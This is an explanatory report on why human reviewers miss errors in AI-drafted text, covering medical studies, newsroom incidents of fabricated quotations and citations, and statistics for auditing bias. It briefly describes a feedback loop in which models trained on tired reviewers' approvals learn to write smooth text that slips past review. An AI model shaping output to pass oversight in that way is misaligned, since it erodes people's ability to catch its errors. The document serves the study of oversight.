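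Of the notes the software produced, 63.6% contained at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note. That share fell to 14.7% after the transcriptionists had finished and to 7.8% in the signed notes. The number of such errors fell from 468 to 41 and then to 21, so the transcriptionists removed a net 91% of them and the physicians removed about half of the rest.

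These catch rates are far above one third, for reasons that probably don't carry over to AI-drafted letters. Correcting text was the transcriptionists' whole job, and they normally work from the recording, so they can check what was said. Many of the software's errors were also obvious. In one note "serial" became "cereal", and in another an instruction to follow up in three to five days became "neck veins are evaluated". When a language model gets an appeal deadline wrong, the sentence still makes sense. The housing office can partly recreate the transcriptionists' conditions by assigning review to people who do little else and putting the tenant's records beside the draft.

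### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the cause of missed errors with the clearest experimental support. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image had a suggested rating beside it that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

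Experience helped, but even highly qualified readers accepted many wrong AI ratings in cases they would have rated correctly on their own. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary work, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases.

Explaining an AI system's output to reviewers may not stop them from accepting its errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Making the output easier to check might help more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more often when its output is harder to verify independently.

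People can also check a machine's answer diligently and end up more attached to it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested it in two studies, telling participants in both that the AI was usually but not always correct.

The first study had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave an answer and a level of confidence, questioned a chatbot freely, and then answered again. The researchers had already put the same questions directly to the chatbot, which got three of each participant's four right. The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot every time. They did show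 some judgement, since the conversations typically multiplied the odds they gave to the chatbot's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues tried two remedies in this study. Half the participants first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which matter most for catching errors. That finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. The other remedy, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus, had no significant effect.

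In the second study, 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. For each one they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The list may have been poor, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert.

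Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the later wave, when each correct answer earned $15. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Similarly, a caseworker who confirmed the £50 instalments could feel surer of the 28-day deadline, although the instalments are not evidence for it.

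Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answer first moved people's scores towards the AI's own 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best.

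These participants had little specialist knowledge to add to the AI's. Recchia and colleagues also discuss a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that when people alone outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. A caseworker who can ring the repairs desk has access to information the model lacks, and is more likely to improve its reply than an outsider with a search engine.

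### Anchoring on the draft

A reviewer who starts from a draft tends to stay close to it. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied this in 2023 with six radiation oncologists and 100 invented messages from cancer patients. The oncologists first answered messages as they usually would, then edited replies that GPT-4 had drafted. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160.

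The content of the replies changed along with their length. Two other physicians sorted it into ten categories. The mix of categories in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but both differed sharply from what the oncologists wrote unaided. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies and were less likely to tell the patient to come in. Agreement between oncologists also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient when they were supposed to use the model to phrase their own.

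Some of this is harmless or even good. A busy oncologist may be glad to send a fuller explanation, and consistent advice is usually better than inconsistent advice. But it is dangerous when the draft is wrong. The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and that one posed a risk of death. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* attributes the errors mostly to misjudged urgency and less to incorrect medical facts. Newer models may misjudge urgency less often, but a reviewer's tendency to follow the draft doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

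The usual remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's answer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave an answer first and still deferred, so this step does not eliminate the problem. Neither study included a group that skipped it, so they don't show whether deference would have been greater without it. The housing office could easily adopt a light version by hiding the draft until the caseworker has typed a line on what the tenant needs.

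### Fluent text and convincing sources

People often take good writing as a sign of good information. Mitchell and colleagues list fluent style and the presence of citations among the things users have mistaken for accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, assured language could plausibly worsen automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

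The evidence on citations is better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

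Physicians resisted bad advice far more often when none of the cited sources seemed to support it. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. Apparent support also made them more willing to accept good advice. Physicians who started out wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did.

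Citations that looked supportive made physicians less likely to reject the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a drop in readiness to object than a loss of ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is loose because the physicians decided which citations were supportive and the two kinds of case involved different questions. There were also few cases.

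Source links still help on balance, since physicians corrected almost five answers for every one they spoiled. But if the search program fetches last year's appeals policy, the link will lead to a real page that says 28 days, and a caseworker who clicks on it will be more certain of the wrong deadline than one who never looked.

### Omissions

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, three quarters of the physicians did not reject the ketoacidosis draft, which shows how easily reviewers miss an omission. To reject it, they had to read the parent's message, recognise the condition and notice that the reply did not mention it.

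Omissions are also common. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of software that turns medical consultations into draft notes. Reported rates suggest that the software invented content in 1.47% of the sentences it wrote and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. Of the inventions, 44% could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. That works out to similar rates of potentially serious errors, with inventions in about 0.65% of note sentences and omissions from about 0.58% of transcript sentences. A reviewer who checks only what is in the note would therefore miss a large share of these errors.

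O'Kane and colleagues also report that, in a direct comparison, the AI's notes left out less than notes clinicians wrote themselves. A letter written by a person can also omit the hardship fund. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice because a long, tidy draft looks complete.

Some omissions are easier to prevent than to catch. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained smaller models on examples that rewarded such questions, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose to 29%. Training can therefore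 reduce this type of omission, but the drafts did not necessarily ask the right questions.

Another approach is to explicitly ask reviewers to look for omissions. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 AI-written notes with a form that listed accidental omissions as one of four types of error. The housing office could add a short checklist to its approval screen, covering appeal rights, deadlines and available funds. To find out whether the checklist raises the catch rate, the office would need to compare reviewers who have it with reviewers who don't. Staff can also learn to tick boxes without thinking.

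### Rare errors

People tend to watch less closely for things that seldom happen. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their simulation became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The simulation can't confirm this, because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts, 22%. At the housing office the proportion was 5%, so if people do pay less attention when errors are rarer, caseworkers may catch less than a third of them.

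When errors are rarer, a reviewer can also have good reason to be more reluctant to object. Someone who knows that 95% of drafts are sound should need more evidence before calling one faulty. But the reviewer should also consider the harm a missed error would do, as the 8% threshold above shows, and one who goes by experience alone will leave that out. Improving the model can therefore make review less effective. If a new version makes half as many errors and reviewers then catch half as large a share of them, the number caught falls by three quarters.

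Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether reviewers find them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, with images of weapons. The office would learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors everyone missed. Planting errors would also make them less rare, which might keep reviewers alert, though Mitchell and colleagues do not report measuring this effect.

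The test needs enough planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a caseworker finds 7 of 20, the estimate is 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. If the caseworker finds 70 of 200, the range narrows to 28% to 42%. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including omissions, and the system has to stop all of them from reaching tenants. Including drafts without errors in the same batch would also measure the false alarm rate.

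### Workload

Proper checking is slow. O'Kane and colleagues report simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. At that pace, the housing office's 10,000 replies would take 750 hours a month, compared with 500 hours at three minutes each. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those who didn't, but took longer. An organisation that introduced AI drafting to save time will be reluctant to spend the extra time on checking, and limited review capacity is also an argument against making review compulsory.

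Drafts may reduce mental effort even when they don't save time. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians reported a lower mental load and less exhaustion, although they spent as long on messages as before. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. A survey can't show whether the drafts spared them typing and searching for words, which would be good, or thinking about the patient, which would be bad.

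Giving reviewers extra time doesn't help unless they use it. In the later wave of their second study, Recchia and colleagues explicitly allowed participants to spend more than 20 minutes on each question and paid them for correct answers, but few took longer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving staff between tasks and dropping productivity targets that reward speed. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, a sign of fading attention. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge individual staff. Caseworkers who know they are being timed can also leave a draft open without reading it.

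### Loss of skill

The causes above affect one shift or one letter, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that over months and years, reviewing AI output erodes the skills it requires. Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, but its central idea is older. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare times they must step in. A caseworker who has approved drafts about rent arrears for two years may no longer know the appeal rules well enough to notice a wrong deadline, and one hired last month may never learn them.

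Mitchell and colleagues cite early experimental evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. This supports the idea that they were doing less mental work at the time, but it is far from showing that experienced staff lose the ability to find errors in letters. The best test of that would be to track the same reviewers' catch rates over several years.

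Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions at a pace that is hard to follow. Their answer is weaker for letters, because a drafted reply is a single text that waits until someone reads it, and in that respect is closer to a search result.

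They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' reactions, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, a later version may become better at producing smooth text. The housing office would face this risk if its supplier trained the model on caseworkers' approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI as the main remedy. The office could hold back one letter in 20, or 500 a month, for caseworkers to answer from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial showing how much unaided practice preserves the ability to review. The office could also check those 500 replies to find out how often its own staff make harmful mistakes.

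### A one-third catch rate at the housing office

If the housing office's caseworkers catch a third of the 500 faulty drafts each month, as the physicians did with theirs, they will stop about 167 and send about 333. The physicians were answering invented patients, so their catch rate may be a poor guide to that of caseworkers with real tenants. Errors are rarer in the caseworkers' drafts, which probably makes them harder to catch, but many, such as a wrong repair date, are easier to check against a record than a diagnosis is.

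The remaining harm depends on which 167 errors the caseworkers stop. In the earlier example, 450 of the errors cost tenants £10 each and 50 cost £1,000 each. If the caseworkers catch both kinds equally often, the harm falls from £54,500 to about £36,300. If they stop all the £1,000 errors and 117 of the £10 ones, it falls to £3,330. If they stop only £10 errors, it falls to £52,830. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation were no better at noticing serious errors than minor ones. At least 65% of them missed the misspelt medicine, and 75% missed the ketoacidosis.

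A second reviewer would help less than a simple calculation suggests, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two caseworkers each caught a third of the errors independently, they would let through two thirds of two thirds, or about 222 faulty replies. But when a fluent letter omits the hardship fund, the omission is as hard for the second caseworker to notice as for the first, and the second may read less carefully knowing that a colleague has approved the letter. Newsrooms with several layers of editing have also published AI errors. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and 333 faulty replies still go out after another 500 hours of work.

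## Errors that were published despite review

Publishers that correct an AI error often have to explain publicly how it got past their checks. Accounts from 2025 and 2026 show who was supposed to review the text, what they could have checked it against, and who noticed the error instead.

### Quotations that nobody compared with the original

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had secured a majority government. The article quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched to Carney's party "turncoats" in a March speech, but he never said this. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) includes the newspaper's explanation. The reporter had asked an AI tool for Poilievre's most recent public remarks, and the tool returned links to a video of a speech along with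 what looked like transcribed quotations. The quotation the reporter used was the tool's own summary.

The Times requires journalists to vet the facts that go into generative AI and editors to review the result. The reporter had a link to the video and could have checked the quotation by watching it. An editor who read only the finished article would have seen an ordinary quotation, attributed to a speaker and dated by month, with little reason to suspect that it came from AI.

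A reader apparently found the error. The day after publication, they looked up Poilievre's March speeches, couldn't find the words and asked the reporter about them on the social network Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later, and explained that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the false quotation had also run in print on page A7. The newspaper wrote in its editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

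Later in May the Times reminded its freelancers by email not to submit AI-generated material. The reporter was the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, not a freelancer, and the Times told the Columbia Journalism Review that the email was unrelated (*Erroneous AI*, 2026).

In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published more extensive fabrications in an article about an official economic report on protecting drinking water. The article cited three professors. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, could not trace two of them, and the third was a real researcher at a different university who had never spoken to Berlingske. According to *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), published by B.T., a newspaper in the same group, the article also misquoted the economic report by omitting its caveat that two estimates were uncertain.

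Tobitt (2026) explains how this happened in *AI in journalism*, the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of such cases. An AI tool was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but it never received the article and produced quotations anyway. Berlingske's rules allowed AI for research and summaries but not for writing articles, and required a journalist to work through the tools' output. The editor-in-chief said the case clearly broke both rules. Searching for the three names would have been enough to raise suspicion.

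After Information got in touch, Berlingske deleted seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. An outside consultant then examined the journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found small errors in four of them, none connected with AI. Berlingske allowed the journalist back to work in June.

A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica tried to use a tool to extract exact quotations from a blog post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. By his account, he ended up with paraphrases in his notes and published them as quotations without checking them against the post. He had a co-author, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), so at least one other person had reason to read the piece closely.

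In the *Editor's Note* (2026) retracting the article, Ars Technica said that its written policy already reflected the risks of relying on AI, but that policy didn't stop the reporter from using AI to collect quotations. Tobitt reports that under the site's updated rules, staff may no longer use AI to extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source.

### Texts that editors worked on for months

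Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI reshapes reality, was published with 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, which the book's acknowledgements disclosed. Editors and proofreaders challenged citations. The AI errors that were easy to catch included dead links, false document numbers and quotations without a source. The errors that reached print read smoothly, such as a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never made.

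A New York Times reporter uncovered the problem five days after the book came out, starting with a question about one quotation from an anonymous researcher. The Times ran the story on its front page two days later. Rosenbaum has since prepared a new edition and confirmed Swisher's actual words with her.

The 4,000 changes show that the editors worked hard on the text, but an editor can rewrite the sentences around a quotation without looking it up. Rosenbaum also says that AI altered some quotations during the editing. If so, an editor could have confirmed a quotation in an early round and AI could have changed it afterwards. Rosenbaum has a reputation to defend, so the explanation deserves more caution than the count of 26, which only makes the book look worse.

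Editing can hide signs that something is wrong. In September 2026 the magazine Science removed an article whose author had impersonated Caroline Williams, a real freelance journalist, and had apparently used AI to write it. Tobitt quotes Williams, who saw the original draft, as saying it was "dry, clunky and badly written" and needed several rounds of editing to become publishable. Science has found no specific factual errors, but two of the quotations came from other writers' earlier stories. The editors had improved the prose without finding out where the quotations came from or who had submitted the article.

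South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy before the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026 (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist (Mzekandaba, *Malatsi withdraws SA's draft national AI policy*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He considered AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

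Everyone who read the draft could see the reference list and could have checked it without confidential records. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from Malatsi's later admission. Even a small spot check would probably have exposed the problem. If one academic reference in ten is fake, the chance that 20 chosen at random are all genuine is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so looking up 20 would have had about an 88% chance of exposing at least one fake, assuming the checker recognised it.

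Malatsi promised "consequence management" for the officials responsible (McLeod, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws AI policy after fictitious sources scandal*). According to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), the government now expects a new draft by March 2027, almost a year after the first. South Africa is not alone. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions on which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

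### A rewrite that its own reporters approved

Several of these cases arguably show what happens without human review, since nobody watched Poilievre's speech, searched for the Danish professors or looked up the South African journals in time. A case at the Sacramento Bee in California is stronger evidence that human review can miss errors, because the people best placed to find the mistake did review the text.

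The Bee's owner, McClatchy, has an AI tool that turns its journalists' stories into new versions for different audiences. In April 2026 the Bee published one such version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to CJR, one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the problem even though they had their own reporting to compare it with.

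When someone noticed, the Bee removed the line without printing a correction, which CJR describes as an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. A McClatchy executive replied that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual. The company said an editor later thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. McClatchy therefore confirms the change but not that the line was false.

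If CJR is right, this type of error is particularly hard to catch, because each detail can be true and familiar to the reporter while only its link to the person is wrong. A caseworker could miss the same kind of error in a reply that gives a tenant the correct date of a neighbour's repair. CJR also suggests that the tool gave reporters the extra work of checking for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves.

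Politiken, another Danish newspaper, required a person to check and approve AI-generated fact boxes. In May 2025 it published one with false claims about an author's books and prizes, and admitted that it had not done the check properly. In its printed correction, the newspaper linked the errors to tests of new tools based on its archive, but the editor-in-chief said that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the archive-based one.

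Errors get through when people don't properly review a message and when they review it but miss the error, and these problems need different remedies. An organisation can calculate its overall catch rate by multiplying the share of messages that people properly review by the share of errors they catch in those messages. If the housing office's caseworkers catch a third of the errors in the drafts they check but approve a fifth of all drafts unread, their overall catch rate is 0.8 × ⅓, or about 27%. They would then stop about 133 of the 500 faulty replies each month, rather than the 167 they would stop if they checked every draft.

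### Unexpected uses of AI and trust in earlier checks

Many newsroom rules mainly covered AI-written articles, but several of the errors came from AI used to find, extract or summarise material. An editor looking for machine-written paragraphs could easily miss a machine-made quotation in a paragraph that a journalist wrote. Ars Technica's new rule deals with this directly. The Times's existing rule, that AI work must begin with facts a journalist has vetted, is hard to apply when the journalist is using AI to find the facts.

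AI-written text can also reach a publication through outside contributors. The Times stopped working with a freelance book reviewer who had used an AI tool on a draft. The tool inserted material from a Guardian review of the same book, and the freelancer failed to notice and remove it. Again, a reader spotted the overlap. The Times's editors would have needed to know the Guardian review or run a plagiarism check to catch the problem.

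Another recurring weakness is relying on someone else's check. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona, partly because other Canadian publications had already printed the byline. The editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, called this a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential". The contributor had also reassured the magazine by responding cooperatively to edits for nearly a month. Policy Options (2026) removed the article when it could not resolve doubts about the contributor's identity, and now plans extra identity checks.

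In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI for King Features, a syndication company, and the newspaper's editors did not review it before it was printed. King Features had a strict policy against AI-created content, but the freelancer hadn't disclosed using AI. The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet its own editorial standards.

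Only some of these organisations have said they relied on an earlier check. South African ministers may have assumed officials had verified the references, and Times editors may have assumed the reporter had listened to the speech. Both assumptions would be reasonable in ordinary work. A reporter who copies a quotation from a recording has at least heard it, but one who copies it from an AI tool may be the first person to read it.

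### Nine minutes a story

Proper checks also take time, and some publishers leave very little for them. According to Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026, with a likely total of about 20,000 words a day. That allows about nine minutes per article in an eight-hour day without breaks, or about 14 minutes in a twelve-hour day.

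The average story was roughly 385 words long, so reading it once at an ordinary pace takes more than a minute and a half. The rest of the nine minutes has to cover choosing the subject, finding sources, and producing, checking and publishing the draft. O'Kane and colleagues reported that editing clinical notes took 4.5 minutes per text. At that rate, editing 52 stories would take almost four hours, half the working day.

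Waugh describes most of the output as rewrites of other sources, which take less work than original reporting but must still be checked against the source. At this pace, one person is very unlikely to check every claim carefully. Other staff might help behind the byline, though, and the pace doesn't prove that the stories contain errors.

Fast updates cause the same problem. MediaPost describes a tool at the politics site Politico that updates its summaries so quickly that editors can barely keep up. Although the tool was under editorial control, it put factual and spelling errors on the home page.

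Some published texts show that nobody read the final version carefully. In 2026, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump included what appeared to be a chatbot's offer of extra subheadings, and Bristol Live left a chatbot's offer to write more headlines at the end of a Facebook post. These remarks are far easier to spot than a wrong date because they have nothing to do with the story. Marie Claire Australia also published a chatbot's comment on its own wording. The magazine's publisher said the reporter had not broken its AI policies, which suggests that the policies did little to help catch such errors.

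### Why known cases give no failure rate

One well-documented case proves that a form of review can fail, and often shows which check would have helped. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes a trial in which the Daily Beast used AI, with guardrails, to write 150-word news summaries until an error got through. A magazine commissioned the article but never ran it, so it is weaker evidence than a publisher's own correction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1265* also uses cautious wording about a story that the Norwegian news agency NTB withdrew, referring to five "reportedly fabricated" quotations and a nonexistent security director.

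Even a perfectly documented list of published errors would not show how often review fails, because it would leave out the faulty drafts that reviewers corrected. Suppose a newsroom publishes six faulty articles. Its editors caught 40% of faulty drafts if they saw ten in all, but 99.9% if they saw 6,000. Readers can't tell which happened, because newspapers don't announce the errors they fix before publication.

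The number of failures is uncertain too, because an error is counted only if someone notices it, reports it and gets a response. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who published invented quotations in a newsletter, admitted that he noticed AI-generated quotations in two articles in late 2025 and did not correct them. The quotations came to light because another journalist, Menno van den Bos, looked for them. One of the people misquoted wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

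Known cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can check. A reader can search for a speech, and a reporter can ring a university to ask whether a professor works there. An omission, a slanted summary or a promise the organisation cannot keep is harder to detect from outside. Mistakes in private messages are also harder to find because few people read them. The housing office's tenant may be the only person outside the office who ever reads the office's reply, and she may not notice a mistake because she didn't know the answer when she wrote in.

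A growing list of incidents doesn't prove that review is getting worse. Publishers may be using more AI, and more people are looking for its mistakes. Tobitt invites readers to report missing cases, which makes the list more complete but less useful for measuring a trend.

Systematic checks of published work are more informative. In an earlier edition of the list, Tobitt reports that the technology site CNET audited all 77 of its AI-assisted finance explainers in early 2023 and corrected 41 of them (53%). Editors had written the outlines and edited the drafts before publication. CNET said only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. Van den Bos found unverifiable quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts (28%).

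These percentages are the share of published texts that contained faults, so they don't measure what share of faults reviewers caught. CNET would also have had to audit comparable articles by human writers to find out whether AI made things worse. Its figures concern a much older system.

To estimate a catch rate from ordinary work, an organisation needs to count both the errors that reviewers correct and those that remain. Suppose the housing office's log shows that caseworkers corrected 167 harmful errors in a month. Independent checkers then examine a random sample of 600 of the 10,000 replies it sent and find 20 with harmful errors. That suggests about 333 of the replies sent were faulty, and a catch rate of 167 ÷ (167 + 333), or 33%. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 43%, and it would be lower if the checkers missed errors themselves.

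## Bias across many messages and how software detects it

Checkers who compare sent replies with the records can find a wrong deadline, but they may not notice that the office treats groups of tenants differently, because this bias shows only when someone compares many messages. The first person to read an offensive reply, such as one that mocks a tenant's English, can see the problem.

Suppose tenants write to the housing office about decisions that went against them. The replies can include a reminder of the right to appeal but don't have to, because the original decision notice already explained it. The reminder appears in 90% of replies to tenants in group A and 84% of replies to tenants in group B. A reviewer who sees one reply without it has no reason to object, since a tenth of the replies to group A lack it too. But if group B sends 1,000 such letters a month, 60 more of its tenants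 go without the reminder than would if the office treated them like group A, and some of them may miss the deadline to appeal.

### How many replies it takes to see the gap

Chance alone makes two samples differ, so the office needs enough replies to tell a real gap from a lucky draw. With n replies from each group, the typical size of the chance variation, called the standard error, is:

standard error = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

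Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates, 0.90 and 0.84. With 100 replies per group, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, not much less than the six-point gap.

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The observed gap then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, which is called 80% power. For that, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). Solving for n gives:

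n = 2.80² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.06² ≈ 490

The office therefore needs about 490 replies from each group. With 100 from each, it would detect the gap only about 24% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large, 90% against 87%, would take about 1,770 replies from each group.

Gaps are harder to detect when a group is small. If group B sends only 100 of these letters a month and group A sends 2,900, the smallest gap the office can reliably detect in a month is about ten points. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest detectable gap for each group, so that auditors can tell when they have too little data to reach a conclusion. The housing office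 could pool several months of letters, provided the system stayed the same throughout.

Even a significant gap does not prove that the model responds to group membership. Group B may write more often about repairs, and replies about repairs may seldom mention appeals. The office can compare replies to similar letters, but it can match letters only on the features it has recorded. It also has to know which group each tenant belongs to.

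### Paired tests

A paired test removes both difficulties because the tester controls how the letters differ. The housing office gives the system two versions of each letter, identical except for a group marker such as the name, with the same instruction and records. Someone then scores each reply on an outcome chosen beforehand, here whether it mentions the right to appeal, and subtracts one version's score from the other's. The average difference across all pairs is the estimated effect of the marker.

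Suppose the office does this with 500 letters and gets these results:

| | Version B mentions appeal | Version B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A mentions appeal** | 405 | 45 |
| **Version A does not** | 15 | 35 |

Version A's replies mention the right 450 times (90%) and version B's 420 times (84%). The two versions agree on 440 letters. Only version A's reply mentions the right for 45 of the others, and only version B's does for 15, so the difference in means is (45 − 15) / 500, or six points. Its standard error is √(60 − 30²/500) / 500, or about 1.5 points, and the true effect plausibly lies between three and nine points. Two separate samples of 500 replies would have given a wider range, from about two to ten points. Pairing narrows the range because each letter is compared with itself. With results like these, about 255 letters, each sent in two versions, would be enough for 80%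 power.

Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same letter can get different replies. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring this "noise floor" by running the same prompt repeatedly. They cite an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their answers to identical clinical prompts in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs. At the housing office, the replies differ in 60 of the 500 pairs (12%), and replies to identical copies of each letter might differ just as often. But random changes would favour each version about equally, so a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 tests.

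The share of pairs that differ, often called the flip rate, mixes bias with instability, while the difference in means isolates a shift in one direction. But the difference in means can miss bias if its effects cancel, as when a name makes replies more helpful in letters about rent and less helpful in letters about repairs.

An office that runs many tests will also find some gaps that are due to chance. At the 5% level, one test in 20 comes out significant even if the system treats everyone alike. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, which would produce about 69 false findings on average, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

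### Summaries and advice that changed with gender

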